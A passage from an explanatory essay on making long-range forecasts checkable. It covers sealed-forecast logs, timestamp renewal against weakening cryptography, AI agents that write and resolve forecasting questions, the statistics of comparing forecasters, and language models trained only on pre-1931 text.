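Timestamps cannot expose either trick, because every date is genuine. The published root of a hash tree cannot either, because it has the same length whether it covers one file or a million. Readers need a complete list of everything the forecaster sealed. Clinical trial registries offer a model, since an entry stays public even if the trial fails. A forecaster could similarly announce in advance that only entries in one named log will count. The log's operator would number each entry and immediately publish its hash and author, even if the text stayed secret for decades.

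For records where the order matters, such as laboratory notebooks, Bayer and colleagues recommend linking the entries in a single chain. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so if somebody removes entry 512, the hash in entry 513 no longer matches the entry before it. Outsiders should keep copies of the latest hash, because otherwise the operator could rebuild the whole chain without anyone noticing. Public logs of website security certificates work similarly, with independent monitors checking that the operators only ever add entries.

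The log also needs a rule for forecasts that nobody opens. One option is to give them the worst possible Brier score, 1 on every question. The forecaster who opened one of the 1,024 files would then average 0.999. If they opened all of them, they would average 0.5, because each question has the wrong answer in half the files. That is still worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. The rule is harsh on people who lose a file by accident, but a milder one would give forecasters a reason to lose bad forecasts on purpose.

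A determined cheat could open several logs under different names. Checking identities would help, though a large company could still ask its employees to register separately. Readers should be most suspicious of someone who points to a log only after the outcomes are known.

### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

In their 1992 paper, Bayer and colleagues mentioned MD4 as one of two hash functions that seemed "reasonably secure". Within about four years, the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin had produced a collision, meaning two different files with the same MD4 hash. Researchers found collisions for MD4's successor, MD5, in 2004, and in 2017 for SHA-1, which was published in 1995. None of the three stayed secure for 30 years. SHA-256 dates from 2001 and nobody has published a practical attack on it, but a forecast to 2056 would need it to stay secure until it was 55 years old.

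A forecaster who could create collisions in 2026 could prepare a "yes" file and a "no" file with the same hash, then reveal whichever turned out to be right. Matching a new file to an already published hash is much harder, and nobody has managed it even for MD5 or SHA-1. So if researchers first learn to create SHA-256 collisions in 2045, the hashes that honest forecasters published in 2026 will not become worthless. A forecaster can also publish hashes from two unrelated functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, because a cheat would then need a pair of files that collide under both.

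A signed timestamp can also be forged if someone steals the secret key or finds a way to calculate it. The key's certificate expires, often after ten years or less. A genuine signature is still genuine after that, but the certificate's issuer may stop reporting whether the key has been stolen, so later readers can't rule out a forgery.

An archive can keep a forecast's date provable by adding a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, while the old method still works. Suppose an archive in 2034 timestamps a forecast together with its timestamp from 2026. The new timestamp shows that both existed in 2034. If nobody could forge the older timestamp at that point, the 2026 date remains credible even after somebody breaks the old method in 2040. If the archive waits until 2041 to add the new timestamp, it can prove only that the forecast existed by 2041.

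A renewed timestamp should cover both the document and its old timestamp. The old timestamp contains only the document's old hash, so once people can create collisions, a cheat may be able to attach a different document with the same hash. If only the old timestamp was renewed, the renewal would fit both documents. Haber and Stornetta mistakenly thought in 1991 that renewing the timestamp alone was enough. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later by renewing the document and timestamp as a pair.

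RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, sets out two ways to renew a timestamp. If only the signature or certificate is ageing, the archive timestamps the old timestamp without opening the files. If the hash function is weakening, the archive must hash every file again with a new function, together with the earlier timestamps. A hash tree lets it renew thousands of files at once. An archive that stores only hashes cannot rehash the files, so the owner of a sealed forecast must either give the archive the text in confidence or stay available to hash it again. A record kept from 2026 to 2056 might need three or four renewals, and somebody has to remember to do them and pay for them.

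### What the warnings of late 2026 affect

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One of these standards, ML-DSA, is a digital signature method that timestamping authorities could adopt. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even against the weakest version of ML-DSA, the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG expects the attack to improve and advises designers to make each method easy to replace.

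NIST (2026), the US agency that issued the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. It also urged organisations to move to them faster.

A separate discovery may matter more for old timestamps. On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptography already in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice results (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the new standards,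 and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

None of these statements names the weakened methods. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) tries to infer them from the list of methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told its users to look for. It concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The list did not include RSA, an older signature method. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. This evidence is inference and hearsay, but it is specific enough to act on.

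If Valsorda is right, someone might eventually calculate an authority's secret key from its public key and forge backdated timestamps. Anyone who holds a timestamp signed with a 256-bit elliptic curve should therefore renew it now. Entering the file and its timestamp in a public ledger would establish the date without relying on another signature. An authority could also switch to SLH-DSA, a signature standard NIST issued in 2024 whose security depends only on hash functions.

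The official statements report no weakness in any hash function, so hashes printed in newspapers should be unaffected. OpenTimestamps is a slightly harder case because it relies on Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve. An attack that let thieves spend other people's coins could ruin the currency. But hashes link the old blocks, so surviving copies of the block headers would still date the files.

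Somebody could also read an archived, encrypted forecast decades before its release if the encryption method is vulnerable. Spies already copy encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. They still could not alter the forecast without changing its hash.

Advice about signatures has changed often enough to make renewing them a routine expense. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the NSA urged people to replace RSA with elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later it told those who had not yet switched to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant methods. NIST published the first of these in 2024, and the NSA now wants its users to adopt them immediately. A record signed in 2005 would have needed renewal at least once in the 21 years since.

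### Keeping the words as well as the date

A hash is useless if the file it was computed from is lost. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible ten years later. At that rate, Jeremy Keith had about a 41% chance of winning his bet that a web address would fail within eleven years, and only 24% of pages would survive for 30 years. The 24% estimate may be too low, because pages disappear fastest when they are new. Of the pages Pew sampled from 2023, 8% were gone by October of that year.

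Links in carefully edited writing decay as well. In 2021, researchers at Harvard published a study of more than two million links in *New York Times* articles. Of the links to specific pages, 25% no longer worked, including 6% of those from 2018 and 72% of those from 1998. In a sample of links that still worked, 13% led to pages whose content had changed substantially. A changed page could mislead a judge more than a dead link, because a dead link is obvious. A forecaster should therefore save a copy of every page that the resolution criteria depend on, including the data source's definitions, and hash the copies together with the forecast.

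The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves a dated copy of most public pages on request. But it sometimes removes pages when their owners ask, and a cyberattack in October 2024 took it offline for days, so it should hold only one of several copies. Libraries in the LOCKSS ("lots of copies keep stuff safe") programme, which began at Stanford University in 1999, store copies separately and compare them regularly. If one copy's hash differs from the rest, the library holding it replaces the damaged file.

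Several copies help only if they are unlikely to disappear together. Suppose each of five libraries has a 20% chance of losing its copy within 30 years. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five is about one in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If all five libraries rent storage from one company, and there is a 2% chance that it closes and deletes everything, the chance of losing all five is at least one in 50. Copies should be in different countries, with different owners and funders.

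The files must also still open decades later. Plain text and comma-separated (CSV) tables are the safest choices because a reader can understand them without the program that created them. For documents whose layout matters, archives often use PDF/A, a version of PDF designed for long-term storage. A spreadsheet that calculates a probability should come with a plain copy of the result, in case future software handles the formulas differently. Storing the AI model that made the forecast takes much more work.

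Converting a file changes its hash, even if the words look identical. Some text editors change the hash just by altering the invisible characters at the ends of lines. The archive should therefore keep the original file untouched and store any converted version beside it with its own timestamp. Most forecasts would also fit on a sheet or two of paper, which people can read without software. A paper copy backs up the wording, but the digital original is still needed to prove the date, because someone retyping the page would have to reproduce every space to match the hash.

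## AI systems that write, answer and settle forecasting questions

A forecast for 2056 needs safe storage, a clear question now and someone to settle it later. Writing and settling questions takes skill, but AI agents can now do much of both. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had its agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and settle them the following January. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and how often it made mistakes.

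### From a news story to a question

The system starts from a seed, a piece of text that suggests a subject. Without one, language models tend to repeat themselves or lose touch with current events. FutureSearch used 2,500 seeds, of which 2,000 came from news articles and 500 from notes explaining long-range revenue forecasts for large American companies. The agents then worked in four steps:

1. An agent with web access read the seed and proposed between one and seven rough questions.
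2. A second agent made each rough question precise by adding resolution criteria. This produced 14,073 candidates.
3. Three more agents rated each candidate for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an AI agent would be able to settle it. Only candidates with the top rating on all three went forward.
4. Software grouped similar questions, and a language model removed the duplicates.

About one in nine candidate questions made it into the final set of 1,499. One was whether US customs would report seizing at least 800 pounds of fentanyl in November 2025, and another was whether the UK's Sentencing Bill would become law by the end of the year.

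Web access mattered from the first step. In earlier trials without it, models invented data sources and wrote questions that were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 even though its organisers had postponed it to 2026.

FutureSearch also paid outside forecasters to rate some of the finished questions. The forecasters accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The published counts add up to 159, but the sample had 149 questions. The percentages fit the sample if the printed count of 122 accepted questions is a typo for 112.

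### Settling 1,499 questions

Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome on the web. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five.

An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. This took 13 minutes per question even with AI help, so one person would have needed about eight working weeks for the full set. The agents had settled four of the 100 wrongly. They had given a yes or a no to two of the three questions the expert annulled, resolved one question yes that should have been no, and resolved another no that should have been yes.

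Missing data caused all three annulments. In one case, the 2025 US government shutdown had stopped collection of the figures. In the other two, the sources named in the question did not publish the figure needed to settle it.

Bosse and colleagues estimate from these counts that 3.9% of the system's questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the agents settle 4.9% wrongly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are slightly higher than 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, and Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system matches or exceeds the quality of questions written by people. Because 8% lies inside the interval for annulments, it is safer to say that the system matches that quality than that it exceeds it. Many Metaculus questions also stay open for years,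 which gives them more time to go wrong.

The agents almost never annulled a question. If 3.9% of the questions were unanswerable, they should have annulled about 58, but they annulled five. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro on its own would have annulled none. Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept a snippet from a search page without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed that source. An estimate based only on the agents' annulments would have put the share of unanswerable questions at 0.3%.

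Questions about obscure events that did not happen were especially hard. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so the absence of reports is good evidence that it did not happen. But the Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under particular orders, because a web search that finds nothing doesn't show that the list stayed the same. The question required a search of the official database, and most agents at the time could not reliably fill in search forms.

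Another question was whether a government website would list certain road-safety grants before the end of 2025. In some runs, Opus 4.5 found copies of the page that the Wayback Machine had saved during the period. Gemini 3 Pro checked the page as it stood in January and relied on its "last updated" date. An archive could help a judge in 2056 by saving the named sources on the day a forecast comes due as well as on the day somebody makes it.

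Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate of the forecasters that FutureSearch tested on the questions. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.207 for always forecasting the base rate. But Gemini helped to settle the outcomes, so errors in them could have favoured it. A wrong outcome changes the gap between two forecasters' scores on that question by twice the difference between their probabilities. If 2% of the outcomes were wrong, every error favoured Gemini, and its forecast differed from GPT-5's by 30 percentage points each time, the errors would account for 0.012 of the 0.015 gap. That combination is unlikely, but using a different model as the judge would have removed the doubt.

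### The view from Good Judgment

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has been harsher about AI-written questions. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, Adler (2025) describes asking four AI systems to write forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT's questions tended to be about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. Gemini's relied on exact casualty figures and locations being available. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure it, and many of Grok's questions could be resolved only long after the fighting ended.

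Adler leads Good Judgment's question writers and so has a professional interest in the answer. The tests also differed, since Good Judgment used one detailed prompt, while FutureSearch's agents could look things up and discarded most of what they wrote. But despite that filtering, two of FutureSearch's three annulled questions had the same fault Adler found in Gemini's: they relied on figures that their named sources did not publish. By July 2026, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the company was using AI to help generate questions, with people still involved in all its client work.

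### Three months compared with thirty years

FutureSearch finished writing its questions on 2 October 2025, and they all came due by 31 December. That left less than three months in which their data sources could become unavailable.

Suppose 1% of data sources close or permanently change their definitions each year. After 30 years, 26% will have done so (1 − 0.99³⁰). After three months, only about 0.25% will have, and a check of 100 questions would have a 78% chance of finding no such case. The low annulment rate is therefore almost no evidence about how many 30-year questions could still be settled. The agents that rated the questions could not determine this either, because they had access only to the web of 2025.

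The questions' subjects were also short-range. Many were about whether a large institution would do something it had announced. These nearly always resolved no because institutions move slowly, but many of the same plans would go ahead over 30 years. A forecaster could learn from this set that governments miss deadlines without learning much about which policies will exist in 2056.

ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses software to generate questions from templates and public statistics, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. It asks for forecasts at eight horizons, from a week to ten years (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). The ten-year forecasts from the first round, in July 2024, come due in 2034. ForecastBench settles these questions with the latest available data, so a statistical agency can change an outcome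 by revising its figures. A 30-year record should specify whether the first published figure or the revised one counts.

### Forecasts that run to several pages

Automatic settlement works best for questions with yes-or-no answers, but a chatbot asked about medicine in 2056 is more likely to write an essay.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions that need more than a yes or no, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The forecaster gives an answer and a probability q that it is correct, and a second model decides whether it matches the real answer. The forecaster earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a match and loses q² otherwise. Two grading models agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them right at least 95% of the time. But the correct answers were usually one to three words long, and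 numerical ones were excluded.

An essay can't be graded by matching it to a short correct answer. If it makes ten independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%, so a grader who marks the essay as a whole will usually mark it wrong. To mark the claims separately, the grader has to decide which sentences are claims and how much each one counts, which Spicer's models could not do consistently even for one newspaper article. Separate marking also lets writers raise their marks by adding safe claims.

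A question-writing agent could turn the essay into 20 precise questions the day it is written. The model that wrote the essay could then give each question a probability and confirm that together the questions represent its view. The judge in 2056 would score those 20 probabilities and use the essay only to understand the reasoning.

### AI forecasters and skilled people

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on ordinary short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In 2024, Karger and colleagues had found that superforecasters clearly outperformed every model.

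The superforecasters in that comparison answered only once, in July 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts.

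Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, and participants could see the current price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on these questions than they would have by repeating that number. No entry did demonstrably better after allowing for the many comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing better, so the two may be equal partly because neither could add much to the market's forecast.

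Metaculus avoids both problems by having a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, or bots, and hiding the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest results. On the scale below, zero is a draw and a negative score means the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
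|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is so small that it could easily be luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

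Nobody knows how far this success extends to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Alexander also notes that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

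### How many outcomes it takes

Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose every question in a set truly has a 70% chance of resolving yes. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. On each question, the better forecaster's advantage in Brier score is

d = (0.6 − y)² − (0.7 − y)²

This is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 if the event happens (y = 1) and 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 if it doesn't (y = 0). The average advantage is

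0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

Luck easily hides an advantage this small. The two possible values of d are 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.0917. Averaging over n independent questions reduces the typical error, called the standard error, to 0.0917/√n. The expected advantage equals two standard errors when

0.01 = 2 × 0.0917/√n

which gives n = 336.

Even with 336 questions, the observed gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. The test would need about 680 questions for an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors. If the judge also got 2% of the outcomes wrong at random, the test would need about 480 questions, instead of 336, for a roughly 50% chance.

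More generally, if the true probability is q and the worse forecaster is off by δ,

n = 16q(1 − q)/δ²

Halving the error to five percentage points raises the number of questions needed to 1,344. Distinguishing a correct forecast of 2% from an incorrect one of 1% takes 3,136 questions, so forecasts of rare disasters are hard to check. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that separating a good forecaster from a great one takes over 1,000 questions.

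An AI system can answer that many questions in a day, but the questions also have to be independent. If the outcomes of each pair have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, a set of 1,000 questions is worth 91, and no set, however large, is worth more than 100. Forecasts for 2056 will probably be correlated, because a major war or a long period of fast economic growth would affect thousands of them at once. A developer should therefore spread its questions over unrelated subjects and many due dates.

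### What to store about an AI forecaster

The same model can produce different forecasts with different instructions, sources or settings, so a later reader who sees only "GPT-5 gave this a 30% chance" can't tell exactly which system's accuracy a score measures. ForecastBench's own test models, for instance, had a median score of 68.1 on market questions when their prompt included the market price and 51.5 when it didn't, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Outside entrants don't publish what was in their prompts, so readers can't tell how much their systems relied on the price.

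Settings may matter too. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, a bot using GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 points with the model's reasoning effort set to high and 6.47 without that setting, although the margins of error overlapped. A useful record would contain:

- **The exact model version.** Some names are aliases, which a company can point at a newer model without changing the name. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) distinguishes these from fixed version identifiers.
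- **The full prompt as sent.** Metaculus' standard prompt has blanks for the date, the resolution criteria and a news summary, so the empty template isn't enough. It also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which could affect a 30-year forecast considerably.
- **The retrieved pages.** ForecastBench asks superforecasters for their search terms and useful web addresses, but since links decay, the record needs the text that the model read.
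- **The settings.** These include the reasoning effort and the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses when choosing words.
- **Every answer, and the rule for combining them.** The bot that won Metaculus' spring tournament used several search services and combined the results of repeated runs. A final figure of 30% could come from ten answers near 30%, or from five near 0% and five near 60%.

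FutureSearch's study shows the value of saving sources. Its agents collected evidence for each question in October 2025, so when Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of the year, FutureSearch could test it on the evidence GPT-5 had gathered.

The record should also keep each probability and outcome separately from any published score. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their two-year-old forecasts had not changed. The score fell because its scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

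### When the model is retired

A model that makes a 30-year forecast will probably be unavailable long before the forecast comes due. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists the shutdown of GPT-5, little more than a year after the model made its forecasts for FutureSearch. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, contrary to its usual practice, did not shut it down entirely. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for future models.

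Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that the promise doesn't cover what happens if the company closes, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the preservation. Preserving the weights also doesn't give outsiders access to them. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can't use retired models for comparative studies, and says only that it hopes to make past models public again someday.

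Developers can let others rerun a forecast by using a model whose weights are public. Chandak and colleagues released their model's weights, code and data. The model has about eight billion weights, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes in a common format, so a library could easily store them. The library would also need the software that runs the model and, eventually, a way to emulate the computers of the 2020s.

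Scoring a forecast requires only the stored probability and the outcome. A working copy of the model would also let a judge run new consistency checks or ask the model how it interprets an ambiguous phrase. Its answer would be weak evidence of what the forecast meant in 2026, because the model might answer differently each time.

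## Language models trained only on old text

Researchers must wait until 2056 to score an AI forecast for that year. But they can already score forecasts about 1960 from a language model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. Financial analysts call this backtesting, which means running a forecasting method on old data and comparing the results with what happened next.

Telling a current model to ignore the last century would not be enough. Li and colleagues found that models cannot fully set aside what they have learned. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

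The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. The AI researcher Owain Evans proposed this in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. One of his examples was a model trained only on text up to 2019. Researchers could show it the first reports of Covid-19 and see how well it forecasts the next six months.

### Talkie and the events after 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court judgments. To test how it handled events after 1930, they calculated the model's surprisal (how improbable a text is under the model) for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature.

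A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Surprisal converts the probability of the piece that actually comes next into bits:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Suppose a model is given the text "They crossed the Atlantic by" and assigns a probability of 1/4 to "steamer" and 1/4,096 to "jet". The surprisal is 2 bits if the next word is "steamer" and 12 bits if it is "jet". Surprisal is the logarithmic score with a different base, applied to words instead of events. Dividing a description's total surprisal by its length in bytes (one for each letter or space) makes long and short descriptions comparable.

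Talkie's average surprisal rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

### Why surprisal is not a forecast

Surprisal measures how predictable a particular sentence is, not how likely the event is, and people can describe the same event in many ways. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie's surprisal averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. For a 50-character description, that difference makes the exact wording about ten million times less probable, but it doesn't show that the event itself was that much less likely.

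New vocabulary probably accounts for much of the rise. A model with a 1930 cutoff would need many bits to encode "Sputnik" even if it gave a high probability to artificial satellites. In Luo and colleagues' version, the scored text also includes the year, and 1969 seldom appears in old books. The levelling off may mean only that names from the 1990s are no harder for the model to predict than names from the 1960s.

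Luo and colleagues also tested a modern model, Llama 3.1, whose surprisal stayed roughly flat from decade to decade, so descriptions of later events are not inherently harder to predict. But Llama's training data covered both the events and the new words, so the comparison can't separate their effects on talkie's surprisal. On 38 events after Llama's 2023 cutoff, its surprisal was 42% higher than on earlier ones, close to talkie's rise of 41%. English had hardly changed in the meantime, which hints that vocabulary is not the whole explanation. However, 38 events is a small sample, and recent news also contains new names.

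Another of their experiments shows how much wording affects accuracy. They took a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday scene, and had a modern AI model rewrite some of the questions in the style of the 1800s. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The rewording raised the accuracy of their own model, trained on text up to 1913, from 36% to 40%, and lowered that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, from 66% to 54%.

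Researchers could cancel much of this effect by comparing two sentences that differ only in the outcome. Suppose "A Democrat won the American presidential election of 1960" has a surprisal of 40 bits, and the same sentence with "Republican" has 41. The first is twice as probable, so if these are the only possible outcomes, the implied forecast is 67% for the Democrat. A model might still give "Democrat" a higher probability because the word is more common in its training text, so researchers would need to check this method on many elections.

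The published tests score only events that happened, so they can't show whether a model would have given equally high probabilities to events that didn't happen.

### TypewriterLM and its 2,344 events

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They used a benchmark of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test the model's knowledge of events up to 1913 and to check for any knowledge of later ones.

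For the second part of the test, they described an event and asked the model what it was and when it happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could identify, and Gemini also marked the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail. These are the results for the versions tuned to answer questions:

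| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low rates in the right-hand columns do not rule out leakage, because a model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of any later text that leaked into it. TypewriterLM gave a correct detail for about one in five events before its cutoff. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its 0.6% rate for later events would mean that about 3% of those events appeared in its training text. The true share could be higher, because a stray mention is harder to learn than an event that hundreds of books describe. It could also be lower, because some of the correct details may have been lucky guesses.

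### How later knowledge gets in

Leakage, meaning information from after the supposed forecast date, can enter through the books. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a book from 1925 whose 1960 edition has a new preface. Library catalogues may also list a volume of a journal or yearbook under the year the series began. An early version of TypewriterLM correctly dated the American Civil Rights Act to 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the answer to the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

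Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate programs for reading scanned pages, which are modern AI models, sometimes inserted later information into old text. They used older software instead, but it made errors. In their experiments, models trained on its raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Developers can also introduce modern habits when they tune a model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule, limiting each answer in their tuning data to words from a particular old passage plus basic words such as "the", but they still used modern AI to help write the questions and select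 the examples.

Levine and colleagues tried to filter out later documents, but talkie still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. That would give it an unfair advantage on questions about Europe in 1960. A few leaks can also make a model appear skilled at forecasting. Suppose a model with no foresight gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each of 100 questions. If leaked text lets it answer ten of them perfectly, its average improves to 0.225.

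### What a model scores without knowing the answer

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) show in *Reading or Remembering?* why testing for leakage by checking whether a model does better than chance can mislead. They gave models only a date, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2% at an annual rate. They measured the answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

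A small model whose training text ended in 2011 scored about 0.6 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which that text could not have covered. The 95% interval, roughly 0.44 to 0.73, includes 0.5, the level expected by chance, so the result may be luck, or it may reflect a general expectation about dates that happened to suit the period. A set of models scored 0.79 on a similar question, whether the US central bank had raised or lowered interest rates, across 31 decisions whose outcomes could not have been in their training text. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the 0.79 score and drew no conclusions from that question.

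Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on the growth question. Six of them clearly outperformed a series of small models, each asked only about quarters after its training text ended. Comparing models on the same questions is a better test of memory than comparing them with a coin toss. The study also suggests a precaution for backtesting. If a model trained only on text up to 1930 beats chance on questions about 1960, researchers should check whether a crude rule, such as predicting no change, does equally well.

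### Replaying the recent past

For recent events, researchers can use an ordinary model and control what it reads. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a system that replays questions from the prediction market Polymarket alongside 18.8 million dated news articles. It limits leakage in three ways:

- The test questions ran from March to June 2026, after the models' training text ended or, where that date was unknown, after their release.
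- On each simulated day, the search tool returns only articles dated that day or earlier.
- The scoring program keeps the outcome hidden from the model.

All 12 models did better with the search tool than without it, though none matched the market's prices. The articles' dates are a weak point because a publisher can edit a story without changing its date. *Hindcast* avoids this problem by using monthly copies of the discussion site Reddit that nobody alters afterwards. FutureSearch warns that the models can change too, because a company making minor repairs to a supposedly fixed model could also retrain it on later material. FutureSearch has never seen this happen in its tests.

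These systems can measure forecasts over weeks or months. They cannot reach back decades, because current models have already read about those decades.

### Towards a thirty-year test

Nobody seems to have asked a model trained on old text for explicit probabilities of events decades later, scored its answers and published the results. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting as a future use, and Levine and colleagues plan to measure how it changes with model size and forecast horizon.

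The forecasts talkie has made in conversation are as hard to score as those of the 1960s. The Decoder reports that talkie's reply to a question about a second world war was that none was likely, but that a spark "may be applied at any moment". Its description of 2026 had steamships taking ten days between London and New York, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. This suggests talkie mixes a century or more of old writing instead of reproducing what a well-informed person expected in 1930.

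Asking the model for a written percentage may not work well either, since few authors before 1931 gave one. Reading the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" could be more reliable. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. Talkie did best of the seven models they scored by the probabilities assigned to possible answers, but it could not compete with commercial models at writing its own answers. Tuning Talkie for conversation cut its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions from 44% to 25%.

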